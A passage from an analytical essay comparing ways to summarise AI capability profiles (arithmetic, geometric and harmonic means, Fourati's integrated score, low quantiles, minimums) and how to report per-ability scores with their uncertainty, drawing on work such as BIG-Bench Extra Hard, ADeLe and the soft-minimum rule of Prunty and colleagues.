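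0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

If c is the constant that replaces the zero, the geometric mean is

(0.009072 × c)^(1/10) ≈ 0.625 × c^(1/10)

When c is one millionth, c^(1/10) is 0.251 and the geometric mean is 15.7%, which Fourati rounds to 16%. When c is one hundredth, c^(1/10) is 0.631 and the geometric mean is 39.4%. Each tenfold reduction in c lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, so the mean approaches zero as c does. The next table repeats the calculation for both models and for the integrated score.

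| Constant that replaces a zero | Geometric mean, GPT-4 | Geometric mean, GPT-5 | Integrated score, GPT-4 | Integrated score, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% | 12% | 36% |
| 0.000001 (Fourati's choice) | 0.2% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001% | 4% | 7% | 23% |

The integrated score has only part of this problem. As the constant shrinks, GPT-5's score levels off at about 22%, because the power means with p above zero stay positive even when a domain scores zero. Larger constants have more effect, and replacing the zero with 0.01 raises GPT-5's score by half, to 36%. Fourati regards 24% as an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, but the bound holds only for a constant about as small as his.

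One hundredth would also be easier to defend as a noise floor. At 95% confidence, a hundred failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million failures.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 everywhere else. He reports a substantial rise in the integrated score and takes it as a sign that closing one critical gap can make the whole system much more robust. By his formula, the score rises from 24% to about 55%, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%. Most of the increase in the integrated score comes from memory no longer being zero. A memory score of 10% would already bring the integrated score to 49%, and raising memory from 10% to 30% would add only 6 percentage points. A grader who awarded a single point for memory could therefore double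 the score of the whole system.

### Seventeen benchmarks and twelve problems

Fourati's second application uses the 17 benchmarks from Google's Gemini 3 Pro report. None of the scores is zero, so the constant has no effect. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest power mean at every p in his range, and its integrated score was 67%. He found that models with similar averages could have very different power means when p was low. The table, calculated from the scores he lists, shows the same pattern.

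| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without MathArena Apex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 29.6 |

The last three models are within 3 points of each other on the arithmetic mean, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's harmonic mean is two and a half times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Fourati attributes such differences to coherence, or balance among abilities. Much of this difference comes from MathArena Apex, on which all three models scored below 2%. Without that benchmark, all three harmonic means at least double, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtakes GPT-5.1.

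*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that MathArena Apex includes only problems that each of four models failed on all four attempts. Twelve problems met this condition. Scores near zero are therefore partly a result of how the test was built, and they are weak evidence of how poor a model is at mathematics. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on a different mathematics test in Fourati's list.

The benchmark has only 12 problems, so a model that learned to solve one more reliably would gain 8.3 percentage points. If GPT-5.1 did so, its harmonic mean over all 17 benchmarks would rise from 10.8 to 24.9, and its arithmetic mean by half a point.

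### The harmonic mean in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning benchmark from Google researchers, uses the harmonic mean as its main score. It replaces the 23 tasks of an older benchmark, on which the best models were scoring over 90%, with harder ones such as recognising sarcasm, finding errors in a chain of reasoning and scheduling meetings. Nearly all the new tasks have 200 questions. The researchers kept making each task harder until two of Google's own models scored below 70% on it.

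They wanted a summary that rewards consistent reasoning, and they thought an ordinary average could be misleadingly high when a model does very well on a few tasks and badly on others. To handle zeros, they added 1 percentage point to every score before taking the harmonic mean. Recalculating the results from the task scores shows that they did not subtract the point afterwards, so a model that failed every question would score 1%. The table compares their harmonic means with the plain average of the 23 tasks.

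| Model | Average of tasks | Harmonic mean, after adding 1 | Lowest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.3 | 44.8 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35.2 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 20.2 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek R1 ranks second by the plain average but fourth by the harmonic mean. It scored over 75% on three tasks, but 1.5% on one and zero on two others. OpenAI's o3-mini loses much less under the harmonic mean because it has no score near zero.

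Some of the low scores may not reflect poor reasoning. R1 got 8.0% on logic puzzles where random guessing would get 15.4%. Kazemi and colleagues found that models scoring below the level of guessing had mostly run on until their output broke down, without giving an answer that the grading program could read. A limit on useful output length is a weakness, but when it lowers scores on several tasks, the harmonic mean counts it several times.

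The added point matters as much here as Fourati's constant does in his geometric mean. If Kazemi and colleagues had added 0.1 instead of 1, GPT-4o's score would have been about 1.0% instead of 6.0%. A single answer on the hardest tasks can also change the harmonic mean noticeably. GPT-4o got all 200 questions wrong on each of two tasks. One right answer on either task would have raised its harmonic mean from 6.0% to 6.6%, but its plain average by only about 0.02 points.

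Kazemi and colleagues went back to the ordinary average for a smaller version of the benchmark because it had only 20 questions per task. A model with a true score of 5% on a task would get all 20 questions wrong about 36% of the time, and the harmonic mean would magnify the effect of that bad luck on the overall score.

### Do outside tests support the integrated score?

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2. He points out that both are much closer to GPT-5's integrated score of 24% than to its mean of 58%. He also compares GPT-4's integrated score of 7% with a score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

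The percentages are not on a common scale, so their closeness is weak evidence. If ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles and GPT-5 had scored 50%, the agreement would have supported the arithmetic mean instead. The agreement also depends on the constant that replaces zeros. With a constant of one hundredth, GPT-5's integrated score would have been 36%, twice the higher of the two ARC-AGI-2 results.

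The comparison with BIG-Bench Extra Hard is also flawed because the 6% belongs to GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, and is itself a harmonic mean. Fourati is therefore comparing two summaries that both penalise weak scores. GPT-4o's plain average on the same tasks is about 23%, which is also close to GPT-4's arithmetic mean of 27%, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either kind of summary.

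Fourati's second application does not follow this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro's integrated score over the 17 benchmarks is 67%, even though the model scored 31.1% on one of them, ARC-AGI-2.

A proper validation would test how well each summary predicts performance across many systems. Researchers could calculate the mean, the integrated score and the minimum for fifty models, then test the models on long, varied projects not used in the profiles. If the integrated score were better than the mean at predicting which models completed more of the projects, that would support it, whatever the percentages were. Two models are too few to compare the summaries this way, because every summary except the minimum ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4, and almost any outside test would too.

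Fourati recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the integrated score and suggests using the full graph of power means to diagnose where a system's performance breaks down.

### Averaging the lowest few scores

A simpler compromise is to average a system's lowest few scores. GPT-5's three lowest domain scores were 0, 30 and 40%, which average 23%. GPT-4's lowest three were all zero. The average shows progress between the two models and needs no constant to replace the zeros. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 10%, the average would rise by about 3 points, whereas Fourati's score would double.

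Averaging the lowest few scores also reduces noise. If ten abilities are all truly 60% and each is tested with 100 questions, the average of the lowest three scores would typically vary by 2.1 points between rounds of testing, compared with 2.9 for the minimum. Both would still be too low on average, at about 54.8% for the lowest three and 52.5% for the minimum.

Averaging the lowest few scores lets other weak abilities partly hide the worst one. A profile of 0, 60 and 60 has the same average as one of 40, 40 and 40. The number of scores included can also change a ranking, so evaluators should choose it before testing. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the five lowest tasks average 3.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.7% for Flash-Lite, 2.5% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for DeepSeek R1. R1 is now last of these four, although the last three are too close to separate with 200 questions per task.

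If the evaluator always uses the lowest three scores, the result keeps falling as more abilities are added, as the minimum does. Using a fixed share of the scores prevents most of this. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed share when they measured how much irrelevant text hurt performance on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

### Low quantiles

A quantile marks a position in an ordered list. The 10th percentile is the level below which about a tenth of the scores fall. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that face conditions different from their training data, included a task in which the model predicted a product review's star rating from its text. *WILDS* computed the model's accuracy for each reviewer and used the 10th percentile of these accuracies as the score. The aim was consistently good performance for different users.

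The same collection used the lowest group result where there were only a few groups. It scored models that classify land use from satellite images by their accuracy in the worst-scoring world region. For models that estimate wealth, it used the lower of the urban and rural results. Using the minimum only when there are few groups makes statistical sense, because chance affects the lowest result among thousands of reviewers much more than the lowest among two or five large groups.

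A low quantile stays fairly stable as a list of abilities grows. For the earlier system whose true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected minimum of a hundred abilities is about 35%, but the 10th percentile is about 47%. Increasing the list to a thousand abilities would lower the minimum further but barely change the 10th percentile.

A quantile ignores how bad the scores below it are. A system with a hundred abilities could fail completely on nine of them without changing its 10th percentile. Quantiles also work poorly for short lists. By one common convention, the 10th percentile of GPT-5's ten domain scores is the lowest score, 0%. By another, it lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest, which gives 27%.

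### The summaries compared

The table compares the mean, the minimum and the compromises between them. In the first two columns of results, a system's true score is 60% on each of ten abilities. Nine of the ten tests measure it exactly, and the tenth gives 40% in one column and 1% in the other.

| Summary | One score misread as 40 | One score misread as 1 | When similar abilities join the list | A score of zero | Progress outside the weakest ability |
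|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58.0 | 54.1 | Stays level on average | Counts like any other low score | Counts fully |
| Geometric mean | 57.6 | 39.8 | Settles | Makes the result zero unless a constant replaces it | Counts, unless the result is zero |
| Harmonic mean | 57.1 | 8.7 | Settles, but more slowly | Needs a constant, which can dominate the result | Counts very little if one score is near zero |
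| Fourati's integrated score | 57.6 | 35.8 | Settles | Needs a constant, with a limited effect | Counts |
| Average of lowest three | 53.3 | 40.3 | Keeps falling | Counts like any other low score | Counts only among the lowest three |
| 10th percentile | 40 to 58, by convention | 1 to 54, by convention | Settles | Can be invisible in a long list | Counts only near that position |
| Minimum | 40.0 | 1.0 | Keeps falling | Makes the result zero | Does not count |

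A moderate error on one test hardly affects the power means, which are all within a point of the arithmetic mean in the first column. A score near zero affects them much more, and the harmonic mean loses 51 of its 60 points. These summaries therefore protect well against ordinary noise, but little against a test that is broken or so hard that every system fails it. An evaluator whose profile includes such a test would do better to average the lowest few scores, which limits the damage to a third of the result, or to replace the test before calculating anything.

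## Reporting the whole profile with its uncertainty

All the single-number summaries in the previous section stay the same if two scores are swapped. A system with 40% in memory and 80% in mathematics has the same mean, minimum and power means as one with 80% in memory and 40% in mathematics. A company that wants an assistant to remember its clients needs to know which of these it is buying. It can find out from the full profile but not from these summaries, and it can still calculate any summary from the profile.

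### Intervals and the chance of being weakest

A bare list of scores invites readers to treat the lowest as the weakest ability. To judge whether it is, they need the number of questions behind each score and an interval around it. Evaluators can also estimate the probability that each ability is the weakest, by simulation:

1. For each ability, draw a possible true score from a bell curve centred on the measured score, with the standard error as its standard deviation.
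2. Note which ability has the lowest draw.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times and count how often each ability comes last.

The table does this for an invented system. The last column gives the shares to which the simulation converges, assuming that the errors are independent and that all true scores were equally plausible before testing.

| Ability | Questions | Measured score | 95% interval | Probability of being weakest |
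|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 100 | 52% | 42–62% | 47% |
| Memory | 400 | 54% | 49–59% | 22% |
| Planning | 25 | 56% | 37–75% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 400 | 80% | 76–84% | Almost 0% |

Vision has the lowest score, but the probability that it is the weakest ability is below 50%. Planning scored higher than memory but is more likely to be the weakest, because its test had only 25 questions and its true score could be much lower. If the evaluator extended the planning test to 400 questions and the score stayed at 56%, the probabilities of being the weakest would become 60% for vision, 30% for memory and 10% for planning.

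The average of the lowest draws is not a good estimate of the minimum because, like the bootstrap, it adds a second round of noise to the first.

These intervals also cover only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists three sources: the quality and variety of the tasks, whether the tasks isolate the intended ability, and randomness in a model's answers. The standard error accounts for the randomness, but not for a badly worded prompt or a vision test that mostly measures reading. Evaluators could publish scores under several wordings to give readers some idea of how much the wording matters.

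### Rating questions for the abilities they need

Most benchmark questions need several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question by how much of each ability it demands. Their collection, ADeLe, rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a question is. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* page.

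A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues keep only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, and fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

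Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. On their measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Predicting from a model's average score alone would get 0.5, because the prediction would be the same for every question. A separate program trained on each model's results made the predictions, so their accuracy is better evidence for the question ratings than for the ability profiles.

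*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to compare AI systems with the needs of different kinds of work. The researchers come from the University of Cambridge, the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Universitat Politècnica de València. They started with 18 abilities, and their final set had 19,535 usable questions from 22 benchmarks, mostly text.

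Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the questions using detailed rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the six systems in the study. Prunty and colleagues argue that this circularity is limited because applying a rubric is a different task from answering the questions, and people wrote the rubrics.

Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities because the two raters' ratings of them were barely correlated. The rank correlation was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. Even for these abilities, the raters were within one level of each other on about 80% of questions, so close ratings alone are weak evidence of agreement. For the remaining 16 abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

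Demanding questions tended to need many of the 16 abilities at once, so it was hard to tell from a system's answers which one had failed. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, leaving eight. One of the eight, action planning and simulation, combines planning, memory for procedures, imagining future events, and spatial reasoning.

### The soft-minimum rule

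To work back from right and wrong answers to abilities, Prunty and colleagues need a rule for how abilities combine on a question. They first calculate a margin for each ability the question needs, which is the system's ability minus the demand. Both are on a logarithmic scale, where one more level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. For k margins m₁, …, mₖ, the soft-minimum rule gives

z = α − (1/τ) × ln((e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τmₖ))/k)

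and the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The intercept, α, raises or lowers the chance of success on all questions. The temperature, τ, determines how much the weakest ability matters. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes the average margin plus α, and as τ grows, it approaches the lowest margin plus α.

Suppose a question needs three abilities, and the system's margins are 2, 1 and −2. With α at zero, the results are as follows.

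| Temperature | Combined margin | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (average) | 0.33 | 58% |
| 1 | −0.97 | 28% |
| 2 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Without limit (minimum) | −2.00 | 12% |

If we undo the logarithms, turning each margin into a ratio of ability to difficulty, the rule combines these ratios as a power mean with p = −τ. At a temperature of τ = 1, this is the harmonic mean.

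### Recovering known profiles

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated ones. They gave each a known profile, generated answers from it, and estimated the profile from those answers. The table gives the correlations between true and estimated abilities across the 20 systems.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
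| Information integration and control | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Average of all eight abilities | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Worst-recovered ability | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Every question draws on information integration and control, which includes working memory, so its effect is hard to isolate when abilities are simply averaged. Higher temperatures make it easier to isolate, but they make instrumental reasoning, which concerns how objects and actions bring about results, harder to recover. Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because the worst-recovered ability did best there. This choice relies on a minimum, which makes it sensitive to chance. With 20 systems, a correlation of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.1, so its lead over the 0.73 and 0.72 at other temperatures may be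 luck.

Estimates of overall level also depended on the intercept. When each system had its own, being better at everything looked the same as having a higher intercept, and the correlation between true and estimated overall level was only 0.12. With a single intercept for all systems, it rose to 0.98. Both approaches recovered the shape of the profile, meaning its relative strengths and weaknesses, equally well, with a correlation of 0.92. An overall level therefore has meaning only relative to the other systems in the same analysis.

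Prunty and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of this exercise, which is that at each temperature they used the same rule to generate the answers and to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method can recover profiles if tasks follow the rule, but not whether real tasks follow it. A direct test would fit the real systems' answers at several temperatures and compare how well each fit predicted held-out answers.

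The simulated profiles were also much more even than the real ones. The largest gap between a simulated system's best and worst abilities was about 3.0 levels, while the gaps for the six real systems ranged from 4.8 to 6.5. The method recovered the fairly even profiles well, but that is limited evidence that it can measure a very weak ability accurately.

### The weakest abilities of six systems

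The six systems were three Gemini models from Google and GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. The table gives averages over all six. The standard deviation describes the uncertainty in one system's estimate, and the next column gives the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between that estimate and any other.

| Ability | Estimate | Standard deviation | Strongest correlation | Accuracy on questions that need it |
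|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 56.8% |
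| Object permanence | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 45.8% |

Object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight, was the weakest ability for four systems. Instrumental reasoning was weakest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and action planning was weakest for GPT-4o mini.

The three lowest abilities have the narrowest intervals but are also the hardest to separate from the others. The soft-minimum rule probably explains both. An ability that often limits a system affects more of its answers than one that far exceeds what the questions require, so the answers give more information about it. But when the same questions require two weak abilities, a lower estimate for one and a higher estimate for the other can fit the answers almost as well, and separate intervals do not show this trade-off.

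Correlation between the estimates also affects the probability that an ability is the weakest. GPT-4o mini's estimates are 0.03 for action planning and 0.19 for object permanence, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14. If the errors were independent, action planning would have an 81% probability of being the weaker of the two. The strongest correlation between any two of this system's estimates has an absolute value of 0.75. A correlation that strong between these two would change the probability to 96% if it were positive or 74% if it were negative. Evaluators who use a model like this should therefore simulate all the abilities jointly to include the correlations.

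Which abilities come out weakest also depends on the ratings and the rule. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that need semantic memory and 56.8% of those that need instrumental reasoning, yet the estimates for the two abilities are more than four levels apart. More than 90% of the questions need both abilities, so accuracy alone can't separate them. Prunty and colleagues also warn that level 4 on one ability need not be as demanding as level 4 on another, so their scales don't make abilities fully comparable.

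### Choosing a system from a profile

One objection to profiles is that readers will turn them into a ranking anyway. Prunty and colleagues do this themselves. They asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for 18 work activities, such as research and managing people, and used the answers as weights in a geometric mean of each system's abilities (a power mean with p = 0). Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for every activity.

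They then varied p from −2 to 2. The leader changed for only one activity, administration, and only at p = 2. On average, about 12 of the 15 pairs of systems stayed in the same order throughout, but only about 6 of the 15 also had 95% intervals that did not overlap at p = 0. The ranking is therefore less certain than its stability across p suggests.

The range of p did not extend to the minimum. Ranking the systems by the lowest of their eight published estimates gives almost the same order as ranking them by the average, with only o4-mini and GPT-4o mini changing places. But the minimum puts Gemini 3.1 Pro barely ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, 0.27 to 0.11, and omits the Pro model's large lead in action planning, 4.25 to 2.37. A buyer who needs a system for planning and sees only the minimum would miss the main difference between the two.

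Publishing the profile alongside any ranking, with the weights and the value of p, is the practical reply to the objection. Readers with other needs can then make their own ranking. For instance, GPT-4o mini ranks fourth by average ability but third for building rapport, because of its language and social skills.

Which system to buy, or whether to use one at all, depends on the task, and a profile lets the buyer check the abilities that task needs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. They predict that it will fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. It would probably manage a task with demands of 0, 1, 3 and 0. The system's overall minimum is 1 whichever task it is given, so the minimum doesn't help predict which one it will fail.

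Prunty and colleagues' suitability scores cannot be used for that kind of check, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose candidates for a trial.

### Profiles on a human scale

The DeepMind framework compares AI systems with people on ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.

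Burnell and colleagues suggest reading these profiles across all ten faculties. A system below the human median on any faculty would have significant weaknesses, one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. These are conjunctive rules, so they depend on the system's lowest percentile. Being above the median on all ten is a higher standard than it sounds, since few people would meet it.

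A stricter standard would be the highest human score on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same difficulty applies to the lowest score in a profile.

Readers comparing the two kinds of profile need to know that Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their memory tests, while Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. The DeepMind profiles are still hypothetical because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle competition to build the missing evaluations.

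The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) takes a simpler approach in its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI as a whole on nine five-level scales, from language and creativity to manipulation and robotic intelligence. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* dates the release to 3 June 2025 and calls the indicators a beta version.

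The OECD says each level describes what AI can do "accurately and consistently", so an impressive but unreliable demonstration should not raise a rating. A European Union summary of the OECD technical report lists language, computer vision and data analysis as AI's greatest strengths, and social intelligence, creativity and independent physical action as its weaknesses. A five-level scale is easy for policymakers to read, but it is too coarse to show small improvements, and several abilities can easily tie for lowest.

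### Whether separate scores add anything to the total

School examiners have long had requests for subscores, meaning scores on the separate parts of an examination. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a criterion for when a subscore is worth reporting. It compares two ways of estimating a person's true score on one part:

- from the measured subscore, which accounts for a share of the variance in true subscores equal to its reliability, true variance/(true variance + error variance)
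- from the total score, which accounts for a share equal to the squared correlation between the total and the true subscore

The subscore adds value only if the first share is larger. A short, noisy subtest can fail this test because the total includes many more questions, and performance on related abilities helps predict the ability the subtest measures. The table applies the criterion to ten equally reliable subtests whose true scores are all equally correlated with one another.

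| Correlation between true abilities | Share from the subscore | Share from the total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |

AI scores are close enough together for this to matter. If every pair of measured scores correlated at 0.79, the average in Zhu's study, a benchmark would need a reliability above about 0.89 to pass. With scores around 60%, the systems' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 14 points on a 100-question benchmark, or about 7 points on a 400-question one. A profile made of many short tests may therefore add less than it seems to.

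Haberman's criterion concerns differences between test-takers, so, like a correlation, it can miss a weakness they all share. If every system scored zero on memory, the criterion would not support reporting the memory score. Evaluators who omit a subscore because it fails the criterion should at least publish its average across systems.

### Failures inside a single score

A profile of abilities still averages over the questions within each ability, which can mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' curves, success on some abilities drops sharply once a question passes a certain level. On others, such as knowledge of the social sciences, it falls slowly, so a model fails some easy questions and passes some hard ones. Two models could therefore both have an ability of 4, even though one is much less dependable at level 2. Publishing the success rate at each level would reveal this difference, and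 releasing results for individual questions would let others look for narrower patterns.

Merging abilities also hides failures. Warehouse workers in Prunty and colleagues' survey gave spatial reasoning more weight than the average employee did. The study has no separate estimate for spatial reasoning, so its suitability scores use the estimate for action planning and simulation instead. A system that planned well but reasoned poorly about space could therefore look suitable for warehouse work.

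More detailed profiles would help only up to a point, because a product can fail in ways that ability tests do not cover. Reynolds cites legal research tools whose vendors advertised that their design prevented made-up content. An independent evaluation found made-up content on more than 17% of queries. Burnell and colleagues likewise consider it essential to test a system on the actual work before it is used.
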